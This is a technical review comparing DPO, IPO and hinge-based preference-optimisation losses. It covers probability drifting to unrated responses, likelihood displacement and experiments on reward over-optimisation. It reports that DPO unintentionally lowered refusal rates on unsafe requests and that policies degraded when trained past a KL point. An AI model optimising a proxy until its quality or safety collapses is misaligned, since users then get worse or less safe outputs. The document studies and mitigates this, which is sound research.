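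One proposed requirement is that training should leave the policy unchanged on prompts where the reference model is already ideal, while improving it on others. "Ideal" here means that the policy's probabilities are in proportion to people's preferences. If 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, the ideal policy makes A four times as likely as B.

Suppose two prompts both have this 80 per cent preference. On one the reference model already gives A 80 per cent, and on the other it gives A and B equal probability. With β = 1, the optimal policies give A these probabilities:

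| | Reference already ideal | Reference undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 50% |
| DPO | 94% | 80% |
| Normalised hinge | 92% | 73% |
| IPO | 88% | 65% |

Every loss that improves the model on the undecided prompt moves it away from the ideal on the other one. The proof generalises this example. It assumes one pair of responses per prompt, raters who are never unanimous, and at least one good and one bad prompt with the same preference rate. The optimal gap then depends only on that rate and the loss, so it is the same for both prompts. If the gap is zero, the model does not improve on the bad prompt, and otherwise it gets worse on the good one. The assumption of equal rates is hardly needed for DPO, IPO and the hinge, because their optimal gap is non-zero whenever a majority of raters prefers one response.

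The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on how "ideal" is defined. Going from 80 to 94 per cent is harmful only if the model ought to give the less popular answer one time in five. That makes sense for a question of taste, where variety has value, but much less for a factual question that a fifth of raters got wrong. The main text of the 2024 paper requires only that the policy rank responses as people do, and a policy that gives A 94 per cent still meets that standard. The 2025 paper requires the exact proportions.

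RLHF fails the same test. If the reward difference between A and B is log 4, its optimal policy at β = 1 also gives A 94 per cent on one prompt and 80 per cent on the other. The critique therefore applies to maximising reward with a KL penalty, an objective that DPO reproduces here. It gives no reason to prefer RLHF to DPO, or one of the three losses to another.

Proportional probabilities are also a strange goal for long texts. In the earlier example, one response had a log-probability of −40 and the other −60, a difference that length alone could explain. If 80 per cent of raters preferred the longer response, the ideal policy would make that exact text four times as likely as the shorter one, even if there were many equally good ways to word it.

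The critique's other main requirement is that a very large coefficient should return the reference model and a very small one should return the ideal policy. DPO and IPO both return the reference model when the coefficient is very large, except that DPO fails to do so when each pair has a single label. When the coefficient is very small, both converge on always giving the most popular response. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss on the gap can do better, because a finite gap leaves the policy dependent on the reference model and an infinite one drives the rejected response's probability to zero.

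They demonstrate this with three responses whose ideal probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 per cent and a reference model that gives them 40, 40 and 20. With a coefficient of 0.00001, both DPO and IPO produced only the first response. However, a developer need not use such an extreme value. At β = 1, DPO's optimal policy for the same preferences is close to the ideal, at 63, 32 and 5 per cent. The theorem covers only the end points of the coefficient's range, not what a sensible setting in between can achieve.

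A different test in the two papers shows a more serious limitation, which is that DPO and IPO preserve the reference model's bias between responses that people like equally. On one prompt, the ideal probabilities are 40, 20 and 40 per cent, and the reference model gives 60, 20 and 20. People like the first and third responses equally, so the optimal gap between them is zero under both losses, and the reference model's three-to-one bias towards the first survives at any β. DPO's optimal policy at β = 1 is 67, 11 and 22 per cent, which is further from the ideal than the reference model.

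*Explicit Preference Optimization* proposes losses that avoid these results by comparing probabilities directly. One of them takes the policy's probability for y_w as a share of its total for the two responses, and trains this share towards

λp_ref + (1 − λ)

where p_ref is the same share under the reference model and λ lies between 0 and 1. If a proportion p of many raters prefers A, the target for A's share averages out at λp_ref + (1 − λ)p. When p_ref and p are both 80 per cent, this is 80 per cent for every λ, so training preserves the good prompt.

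With a single label, however, the method loses this property too. At λ = 0.2, the value used in most experiments with this loss, a label for A on the good prompt gives a target of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8, or 96 per cent. Whatever the loss, preserving a good policy requires evidence of how divided people are, and one label per pair does not provide it.

Hu and colleagues also point out that developers always minimise these losses under constraints. Early stopping and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, both restrict the policy, which can break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. In a test with three responses and known rewards, DPO and RLHF gave almost the same policy without weight decay and increasingly different policies as weight decay increased. This agrees with the earlier example of a one-parameter policy.

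The evidence from language models is mixed. *Explicit Preference Optimization* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each method and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions. The new loss had a win rate of 14.64 per cent, DPO 14.62 and IPO 11.16. After correction for answer length, the rates were 20.3, 16.7 and 13.3 per cent respectively, so the advantage over DPO appears only after the correction. These averages do not test the preservation argument, because they combine prompts that the reference model answered well with those it answered badly.

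## What none of the three losses controls

DPO, IPO and the normalised hinge all depend on the policy only through the difference ρ. If training halves the probability of both responses in a pair, ρ and the loss stay the same. The probabilities of all possible responses must still add up to 1, so the probability the pair loses goes to other responses to the same prompt, which may not appear in any comparison.

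### Many policies with the same loss

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues give a very small example. A prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two judgements of one pair. One judge preferred y₁ to y₂ and another preferred y₂ to y₁. If ρ is the log-ratio gap in favour of y₁, DPO's average loss is

½[−log σ(βρ) − log σ(−βρ)]

This loss is lowest, at 0.693, when ρ = 0. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the policy must do the same to reach this minimum, but the loss does not constrain the probability of the unrated response, y₃. Every policy (p, p, 1 − 2p) with 0 < p ≤ 0.5 therefore minimises the loss. At p = 0.5 the policy never gives y₃, and as p approaches zero it gives y₃ almost every time. The limit (0, 0, 1) is excluded because the log-ratio of a response with zero probability is undefined.

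IPO's loss has the same minima here. The hinge loss has more, because its average over two conflicting labels is at its minimum for any βρ between −1 and 1.

In the general argument, the policy is represented as a list of log-ratios, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], with one entry for every possible response to every prompt. Each comparison subtracts the rejected response's entry from the preferred response's entry. The comparisons form a matrix with one row per pair. Each row has 1 in the preferred response's column, −1 in the rejected response's column and 0 elsewhere. The matrix has far more columns than rows, so it has a large null space, which means that many changes to the list leave every ρ unchanged. One such change subtracts the same constant from the log-ratio of every rated response to a prompt and gives the freed probability to an unrated response.

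Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, infinitely many minima put probability on responses outside the data. The first is that some response is missing from the data, which is always true in practice. The second is that the log-probabilities of the rated responses alone can be changed without changing any ρ. They describe the second condition as harder to satisfy and offer conflicting labels as a way to do it, but subtracting the same constant from the log-probability of every rated response satisfies it for any set of pairs. Conflicting labels instead give DPO's loss a finite minimum.

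Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already identified the problem for IPO. Their proof that IPO's loss has a single minimum requires the data to cover every response that the reference model can give, and their appendix gives a counterexample where the data do not. The reference model is uniform over three responses, but the data contain only y₁ and y₂. If judges always prefer y₁ and τ = 1, IPO fixes the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ at e^0.5, or about 1.65, but both probabilities can still fall together. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 62, 38 and 0 per cent reaches the minimum, and so does one that gives them 0.62, 0.38 and 99 per cent.

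These results show which policies minimise the loss, but not which policy training reaches. In the example with conflicting labels, a uniform reference model already minimises the loss, and training would never leave it because the effects of the two labels cancel. If every response has its own adjustable score, a small step on one pair always makes the preferred response more likely. A step can lower the probability of both responses in the pair only if responses share parameters, as they do in every language model.

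### A tree of choices

Rafailov and colleagues tested the three losses on a problem small enough to track every possible response. The policy is a recurrent neural network, which reuses the same parameters at every step. It makes three choices in a row with three options each, giving 27 possible sequences. The researchers first fine-tuned it on three of the sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of those three, with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

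Under all three losses, the policy moved a substantial share of its probability to sequences outside the preference pair, mostly to a few of them. Both the preferred and the dispreferred sequence could lose much of their probability. The pattern was similar at every β, but the results were noisy. In one DPO run, the preferred sequence seemed to keep much of its probability, and three repeats of that run differed in how much probability moved outside the pair. Such variation is expected from a loss with many minima.

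The experiment uses a single pair to exaggerate how little of the response space the labels cover. It shows that the drift can occur outside large language models, but not how large the drift is in them.

### Regularisation on the dataset and on the policy's own responses

RLHF's KL penalty can differ between policies with the same gap. Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 10 per cent each to a preferred and a rejected response, one in a million to an odd response, and the rest to a range of ordinary responses. With β = 1, all three policies below have ρ = 1. Each has a loss of 0.313 under DPO and zero under IPO and the hinge.

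| Preferred | Rejected | Ordinary responses | Odd response | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6% | 5.4% | 80% | 0.0001% | 0.02 |
| 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.7 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 98% | 13.5 |

The offline regularisation that Tang and colleagues identified, the average of ½ρ² over the dataset, is 0.5 for all three. They show that it is closely related to the KL divergence, whose gradient is, up to a constant factor, the average gradient of ½ρ² over pairs of responses that the policy itself generates. A response that the policy has only recently begun to favour therefore counts towards the KL divergence at once, but it affects the offline regularisation only if it is in the dataset.

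Reducing one penalty may not reduce the other, even where both are zero at the same point. Tang and colleagues construct a case in which the policy is a copy of the reference distribution, shifted sideways by an adjustable amount. Both penalties are zero when there is no shift, but the offline penalty also has local minima at other shifts, some far from zero, where gradient descent could get stuck.

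Tang and colleagues also measured both quantities while training summarisation models with IPO's loss at several values of β. In the range where the two were well correlated, the offline penalty rose from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. They conclude that even small changes in the offline penalty can go with much bigger changes in KL. The KL divergence did change ten times as much in absolute terms, but both grew about a hundredfold, so over this range the offline penalty was a fairly good guide to how far the policy had moved.

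The correlation weakened when β was small and the policy moved further from the reference model, which is when a developer most needs the penalty to work. The other losses showed a similar pattern, though KL varied slightly more under DPO.

### Why preferred responses lose probability

Several groups had noticed that DPO often lowers the log-probability of preferred responses, though by less than that of rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and investigate where the probability goes. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

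In their simplest experiments, they trained three small open models with DPO to prefer one single-token answer to another. Each experiment used one prompt, which gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. The table gives some of the results, averaged over ten prompts, at the point in training where the preferred answer had lost the most probability.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable tokens that gained |
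|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes, variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |

The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, so a rise in their probability is harmless, but a rise for "Yes" when the preferred answer is "No" reverses the meaning. The model had only one pair to learn, so no other pairs could interfere, and with 8 billion parameters it can hardly have run out of capacity.

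The explanation lies in how a language model computes probabilities. It represents the text so far as a vector, called the hidden embedding, and has another vector for each token. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the hidden embedding, and a higher score means a higher probability. For a pair of one-token answers, a training step moves the hidden embedding along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred answer.

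In a made-up example with two coordinates, No is at (−2, 1), Never at (−3, 0) and Yes at (2, 1). Moving the hidden embedding by No minus Never, which is (1, 1), changes the score of No by −1, Never by −3 and Yes by +3. If the model started with 90 per cent on No and 5 per cent on each of the others, it ends with 25 per cent on No, 0.2 per cent on Never and 75 per cent on Yes. The gap ρ has grown by 2, as intended, but the model now usually answers Yes instead of No.

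A real training step also changes the token vectors, which helps the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove that if only the token vectors changed in this one-pair setting, the preferred answer would never lose probability. The displacement therefore depends on the change in the hidden embedding.

For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden embeddings along the two texts also matters. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define a score, CHES, as

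H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

and predict that the preferred response loses more probability when this score is higher. To test the prediction, they took five sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained models on each set separately. The ranking by score matched the ranking by fall in log-probability exactly. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the preferred responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as an indicator, did not predict the fall.

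This analysis covers DPO, IPO and SLiC because the loss enters the formulas only through its slope. At a given point in training, the slope sets the strength of the push. It also reverses the push once IPO has passed its target, but otherwise it does not change which responses gain. IPO and SLiC's hinge loss can still limit the damage by stopping sooner, but in the one-token experiments, IPO gave similar results to DPO.

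Razin and colleagues also found a case where displacement made models less safe. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model generated two answers to every request, and a refusal counted as better than an answer that complied. For over 70 per cent of requests both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out requests fell similarly.

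Pairs in which both responses are refusals resemble the pair "No" and "Never", and they tended to have high CHES scores. When the researchers trained on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose. They do not claim that displacement is usually harmful, since DPO has improved many general-purpose models. Displacement is more dangerous when few responses are acceptable. In mathematics, for example, probability that leaves a correct solution is likely to go to a wrong one.

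### When a fall is expected

A fall in the probability of preferred responses does not by itself mean that training has gone wrong. Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall is expected when developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses. Over responses drawn from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the one in the RLHF penalty averages over the policy's. This divergence is never negative, so if the preferred responses resemble samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio must drop below zero as soon as the policy changes. In summarisation experiments, win rates rose at first as the average log-ratio dropped.

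Song and colleagues object to the assumption about the data. They argue that it is more realistic to suppose either that the reference model generated both responses in each pair, so the preferred ones are only part of its output, or that the dataset already existed, so the preferred ones came from somewhere else. Razin and colleagues add that displacement also occurs in base models that have had no SFT. The identity also holds for every policy that differs from the reference model, whether better or worse, so it is not evidence that the lost probability moved to good responses.

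Song and colleagues give a better reason to expect a fall, which is that the best response may be missing from the data. In their example, two features describe each response: y₁ is (1, 0), y₂ is (½, ½) and y₃ is (0, 1). The policy can only learn a weight for each feature, and the data compare only y₁ and y₂. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the two reward weights in the opposite order, which would make y₃ the worst response and defeat the purpose of the example.)

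DPO learns from the data that y₂ is better than y₁ by 4.5. Because y₃ lies the same distance further along the same line, its learned score must also be 4.5 higher than that of y₂. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, the probability of y₃ rises from 33 to about 99 per cent. Both rated responses lose probability, including y₂, which the judges usually preferred, and the policy is much better as a result.

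They found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and comparisons among only 50 of the responses. DPO and online reinforcement learning both lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses while raising that of the best response, which was not in the data. Where the lost probability goes depends on the features. If they reflect what makes a response good, it can go to better responses, but in the example with No and Never, the direction that separated the two answers happened to point towards Yes.

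### What a supervised term adds

The original SLiC-HF loss includes a cross-entropy term, −λ log π(y_ref), which the normalised hinge omits. This term depends on the probability of a single text, not on a difference, so it can make the loss rise when all the rated responses become less likely together.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives an example with three responses in which DPO's solution can assign 50 per cent probability to a good response a, none to b and 50 per cent to c, which has a true reward of zero. DPO's loss does not penalise the probability given to c. The paper proposes adding an SFT loss on the preferred responses and proves that this limits over-optimisation. The added loss needs almost no extra computation, because a DPO step already calculates log π(y_w).

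Razin and colleagues calculate the effect on a single pair. Adding −λ log π(y_w) to the loss adds

λ ‖∇log π(y_w)‖²

to the rate at which log π(y_w) changes. The addition is never negative, so it always pushes the preferred response up. But it outweighs the displacement only if λ is large enough. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term on the preferred responses did prevent the drop in refusals, though filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more.

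The guarantee is weaker for SLiC-HF because its target text is usually not the preferred response. The extra push on log π(y_w) is then λ times the inner product of the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_ref). This is positive when raising the probability of one text also raises that of the other, but it can be negative. The term therefore protects the target text directly, and the preferred response only if the two are similar enough. The SLiC-HF experiments measured the quality of summaries, not whether preferred responses kept their probability, so they do not show how well this works in practice.

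*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) describes SLiC-HF's term as a cross-entropy over the reference policy's responses in general, and explains that such terms keep training from degenerating when the data cover few responses. In this idealised form the term equals KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant, so it penalises the policy for dropping responses that the reference model would give but is much less sensitive to new ones.

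Suppose a policy gives half its probability to an odd response whose reference probability is one in a million, and halves the probability of every other response. The cross-entropy rises by log 2, or 0.69, and would rise by the same amount if the reference probability were one in a trillion. RLHF's KL divergence is 6.2 in the first case and 13.1 in the second. A cross-entropy term can keep the rated responses from vanishing, but when λ is modest, a large share of the probability can still move to odd responses.

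### Coverage theory

Coverage theory studies which responses the data must include for a low loss to guarantee a good policy. Song and colleagues show that DPO needs wider coverage than RLHF, using a case in which DPO learns almost perfectly from the responses in its data but still fails badly. They prove a similar result for IPO. Suppose the reference model gives all its probability to y₁ and y₂ and none to y₃, and DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both y₁ and y₂. The gap between their rewards is exactly right, so the loss is at its minimum. But with β = 0.1, the error multiplies the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ by e^−0.1, which leaves 9.5 per cent for y₃. The reference model never produces y₃, so the policy's KL divergence from it is infinite. Song and colleagues conjecture that other offline losses fail in the same way.

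Language models give every response some probability, so in practice the divergence would be finite, though possibly very large. The positive result for full coverage also helps little, because it only limits the shortfall from the optimal policy to a multiple of C√ε, where ε is the average squared error in the implicit reward and C is the largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y) that any policy could reach. If the reference model gives a 200-token response a log-probability of −139, a policy that always produces it has a ratio of about 10⁶⁰ for that response.

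RLHF has a better guarantee if its reward model's scores lie between fixed bounds −R and R. The optimal RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most 2R/β, so C only needs to cover policies within that limit. C can still be very large, because a policy with a small KL divergence can make a rare response vastly more likely than the reference policy does.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* uses this difference in coverage to explain why PPO outperforms DPO when preference data lack diversity. Song and colleagues are more cautious. Their remedy, which adds a KL penalty to DPO, still did worse than online RLHF, and they suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

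Agarwal and colleagues need the data to cover only the responses of one good policy, π*. This is the policy that would minimise the loss on every possible pair if the true preference rates were known, and they assume that the model can represent it. Their bound is

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2)(Cε/c)

Here ε is how much the policy's loss exceeds that of π*, C measures how poorly the data cover π*'s responses, and c measures the curvature of the loss. The bound assumes that no log-probability exceeds R/4 in absolute value. This assumption excludes the failure that Song and colleagues constructed, so the two results are compatible. It also makes the bound numerically useless for long texts, because a log-probability of −139 requires R to be at least 556, and e^556 is about 10²⁴¹.

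The bound is more useful for choosing a loss. The more curved a loss is, the more tightly a small excess loss limits the error in the gap. IPO's curvature is the same everywhere, while DPO's falls from 0.25 at βρ = 0 to 0.007 at βρ = 5. The hinge loss has no curvature away from its corner. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the squared loss, which also did better than the logistic loss in their summarisation experiment. But better curvature does not make up for missing data, since C enters the bound whichever loss the developer uses. The bound also limits KL(π* ‖ π), which has the same weakness as the cross-entropy term, because it can rise by only 0.69 when half of a policy's responses are absurd.

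### Remedies based on coverage

The most direct remedy is to estimate the KL divergence from responses that the policy generates during training. Song and colleagues do this in Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss on the labelled pairs and adds λ KL(π ‖ π_ref). The generated responses need no labels and no reward model, but HyPO is no longer an offline method because it has to generate them.

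On Reddit summaries, HyPO moved the policy less far from the reference model and improved its win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Pythia model | KL, DPO | KL, HyPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 44.9 | 27.1 | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 69.0 | 49.0 | 44.4% | 50.5% |

The figures are averages over three runs. The smaller model's win rates had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across runs, so the evidence for lower KL is much stronger than the evidence for better summaries at that size.

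Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, stays offline and changes the form of the penalty. The KL divergence averages log u, where u = π(y)/π_ref(y). The chi-squared divergence averages u itself, apart from a constant, so it grows far faster when the policy inflates the probability of an unlikely response. The method combines the two divergences, which replaces log u in DPO's loss with u + log u.

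If implicit rewards can differ by at most 1 and β is 0.1, a policy under DPO could multiply a response's reference probability by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With the extra term, the limit is about 9. Given such a limit on implicit rewards, Huang and colleagues prove that the data need only cover the policy one hopes to match. However, the loss still involves only rated responses, so the limit has to come from the set of policies that training can reach. In the example with conflicting labels, the extra terms for y₁ and y₂ cancel, and (p, p, 1 − 2p) also minimises the new loss for every p.

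Reward-model distillation, Fisch and colleagues' method of training βρ to match a difference in reward, has the same limitation if it uses only the original pairs. Its loss is also a function of ρ, so the probabilities of both responses can still fall together. But a reward model can score any response, so developers can add pairs that no person has labelled, including pairs with responses the policy has made more likely. Those scores are only as reliable as the reward model is on unfamiliar text. Song and colleagues note that Fisch and colleagues also regularise with a KL term computed on the reference model's responses. That term discourages the policy from losing familiar responses but, like SLiC-HF's cross-entropy, only weakly penalises adding an unfamiliar one.

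## Experiments on reward over-optimisation

DPO, IPO and SLiC train without a separate reward model, so the policy has no proxy score to exploit. The policy's quality can still fall if training goes on too long. Rafailov and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training language models with all three losses on the same preference pairs.

### Three losses on Reddit summaries

The researchers first fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries. They then trained each model for a single pass through 92,000 preference pairs with each of DPO, IPO and the normalised hinge, at seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset. They also tested checkpoints from partway through training.

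Under all three losses, the win rate rose with KL up to a point and then fell. Most weakly regularised runs did best about a quarter of the way through the customary single epoch, then got worse while KL kept rising. At the batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate reached its full value only after the first 150.

At the same β, IPO generally ended with a lower KL than the other two losses and lost less quality. DPO and the hinge loss behaved similarly. Model size also mattered under every loss. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the two larger models did. Its quality began to decline almost at once, and it never wrote summaries as good as theirs. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to decline, and with IPO it declined little or not at all.

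With 256 comparisons, sampling error alone can shift a win rate near 50 per cent by about six points either way. Small differences between two runs therefore mean little, and the evidence for the hump is that it recurs across losses and model sizes.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls as √KL increases, but not Gao and colleagues' formula over the quadratic in √KL.

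They repeated the test with Google's Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and found the same kind of decline. They tested only DPO and the hinge loss this time, so the evidence for IPO's milder decline comes from Pythia models summarising Reddit posts.

### Why training metrics miss the decline

Developers who want to detect over-optimisation without paying for a judge cannot rely on the implicit reward's accuracy, the share of pairs in which it favours the preferred response. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no correlation between this accuracy and the win rate for DPO and the hinge objective. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the pairs better and wrote better summaries. The correlation disappeared among models of the same size. The loss did not predict the win rate any better.

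One reason is that halving β doubles the gap needed for the same loss, and near the reference model, doubling the gap roughly quadruples the KL. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It compared two values of β and scaled the learning rate by 1/β, so that βρ grew at about the same pace in both runs. From the first epoch on, the validation losses differed by at most 0.005, while the KL in one run was about three to four times that in the other.

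The probability of the preferred responses is also hard to interpret. As it fell, win rates first rose and then declined. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement, but their plots show only that the fall and the improvement occurred together.

Length is a more specific possible cause of over-optimisation, because preference datasets often favour longer answers and DPO exaggerates this tendency. The researchers used linear regression to predict the log-ratio of a policy's own summaries from their length. Length explained more of the variation in the log-ratio for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more under strong regularisation than under weak. They hypothesise that a policy with limited capacity or strong regularisation learns the simplest feature of the data first.

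Adding a length penalty to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the relation between KL and win rate, but the policy still over-optimised, possibly more than it did without the penalty. At low regularisation, it also did worse than the model trained without the penalty.

They also suggest how a policy could fit the pairs and still write badly, beyond the loss's indifference to responses outside the data. A trained model's token probabilities can be read as estimates of the reward that follows each token. On this reading, the value of a partial text is

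V = β log Σ π_ref(t) exp(v(t)/β)

where the sum covers every possible next token t, and v(t) is the estimated reward from adding t and continuing from there. Most of these tokens never occur at that point in the training data, so no label corrects their estimates. Suppose v(t) is correctly zero for every token except one, which has a reference probability of 1 per cent and a mistaken estimate of 1. The mistake raises V by 0.02 with β = 1, by 0.54 with β = 0.1 and by 0.95 with β = 0.01. A single overestimate can therefore dominate when β is small. This would fit the early declines under weak regularisation, but the argument is an interpretation that they did not test separately.

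### The same question with a gold model

If the win rate falls with GPT-4 as the judge, the policy may be producing worse summaries by any standard, or it may be following the labellers' preferences more closely where these differ from GPT-4's judgements. Tang and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by using one model as both labeller and judge, as Gao and colleagues had done.

The experiments used a preference model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons of summaries, as the ground truth. This gold model relabelled the dataset and later compared each policy's summaries with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent was a strong policy trained on fresh samples with feedback from the gold model.

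The researchers used smaller versions of T5 as policies and trained them with six losses, including the three compared here. (The paper gives the policies' size as 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another; either is smaller than any of the Pythia models.) Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 2,000, and they varied β and the learning rate.

Win rates again rose and then fell as KL grew, but the curves for the six losses were similar, with peaks of about the same height at about the same KL. The best β was about 1 for IPO and about 10 for most of the others. The paper is inconsistent about DPO, since another passage gives its best β as about 1. The conversion between the losses near the start of training predicts only a twofold difference in β between DPO and IPO, and these figures are too approximate to test that prediction.

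When compared at the same regularisation strength β, the losses all reached about the same KL if β was small. If β was large, IPO stayed closest to the reference model, DPO moved furthest, and the hinge loss came in between.

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and had PaLM 2 compare 2,000 summaries from each policy with those of the SFT model. Every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, the peaks were again similar, and head-to-head comparisons at β = 0.1 were roughly even. The best β values were mostly lower than with the gold model, although the task was the same. A β that suits one set of labels and one judge may therefore not suit another.

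The gold model was trained on ordinary summaries, so its ratings may be unreliable when a policy has drifted far and produces strange texts. The experiment did not measure quality on new posts, because the 256 test prompts came from the training set. The curves pool checkpoints from many runs, so they would show a large advantage for one loss but could easily hide a small one.

### Does IPO resist over-optimisation better?

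Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO over-optimised less, while Tang and colleagues found the same trade-off for every loss. The results are compatible because the first comparison holds β fixed and the second compares policies at the same KL.

The formulas predict most of the pattern. The table shows how hard each loss still pushes on a pair once the log-ratio gap has reached 10, as a percentage of its initial push. (Both studies used optimisers that largely cancel differences in the overall size of the gradient.)

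| β | DPO | IPO | Normalised hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 76% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 0% | 100% just below 10, 0% just above |
| 0.5 | 1% | −400% (pulls the gap back) | 0% |

With β at 0.01, the losses are nearly interchangeable, and the learning rate and number of steps determine how far the policy moves. This matches the similar KL that Tang and colleagues measured at small β. At intermediate values, IPO slows down well before the others, which would give it a lower KL at the same β, as Rafailov and colleagues found. At high values, the hinge loss no longer moves the policy while DPO still moves it slightly, which gives the order that Tang and colleagues observed. Real gaps vary from pair to pair, so the table illustrates the mechanism but not where each change would occur in practice.

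IPO's advantage can therefore be explained as stronger regularisation at equal β. IPO also controlled KL better for the 6.9-billion-parameter policy that hardly declined, so that policy may not have reached the KL at which DPO's policies got worse. A developer with a reliable measure of quality can tune β or stop training early, and should expect about the same peak quality from each loss. Without such a measure, a developer has more room for error in choosing β with IPO, but could get similar protection from DPO by raising its β.

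The weak point in this explanation is model size, because the evidence for equal peaks comes from policies with fewer than a billion parameters, while IPO's best result came from the largest model that Rafailov and colleagues trained. A decisive test would compare the losses at equal KL on large models, with several runs of each.

No such test appears to have been published by late 2026, nor any replication of the three-loss study on larger models. Rafailov and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to go further. Aouad and colleagues scaled up only the older experiment on reward models.

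### Warning signs in the token probabilities

The closest experiment at a larger scale is in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which tested DPO, IPO and a hinge loss on Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It used the raw hinge loss, with log-probabilities averaged per token, so its results may not hold for the normalised hinge. It also tracked the log-probability of the preferred responses instead of KL.

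The researchers trained on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs, with six settings for each loss. A proprietary reward model then scored the policies' answers to 433 prompts against those of other chatbots, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers measured quality by the win probability implied by the difference in scores.

Quality was highest when the preferred responses had intermediate log-probabilities. A curve with one bend fitted the relationship better than a straight line, reducing the error by about a quarter for both model sizes. Neither making preferred responses more likely nor widening the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses reliably improved quality. Under DPO and IPO, runs with very large gaps often deteriorated after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the epoch on UltraFeedback. Length does not seem to explain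 this, since the log-probability of the preferred responses had no significant correlation with the length of the policies' answers at either model size.

The best stopping point also depended on the task. Models that kept a higher log-probability on the preferred responses answered more factual questions correctly on two standard benchmarks. Models with a lower log-probability used more varied wording, which at first coincided with better answers to open-ended prompts. Adding an SFT loss to DPO made a difference only when it changed the log-probability of the preferred responses, and raising that log-probability too far could also lower quality.

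The study proposes two warning signs that a developer can compute from the model's next-token probabilities. One is a fall in entropy among the ten most likely tokens, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. Suppose the token from a preferred response starts at 90 per cent and an alternative at 10 per cent, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. As training makes the preferred token less likely, entropy rises to a maximum of 1 bit when the two are equal, then falls if the alternative becomes more likely. A fall after a long rise therefore suggests that tokens from outside the preferred responses have become more likely than those in them. For DPO and IPO, entropy often began to fall when win probability peaked.

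Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising even as quality fell, but a drop in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens signalled the decline. As that total shrinks, the model samples unlikely tokens more often, which can make it switch languages mid-answer. A developer would need to watch both entropy and this total, since they detect different declines.

Neither sign requires a judge, so measuring them takes fewer resources than measuring win rates. However, the researchers identified the turning points by comparing training curves with known win probabilities. They suggest using the signs to stop training early, but this is harder because a temporary dip looks the same as the start of a lasting decline.

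### Updating the reference model

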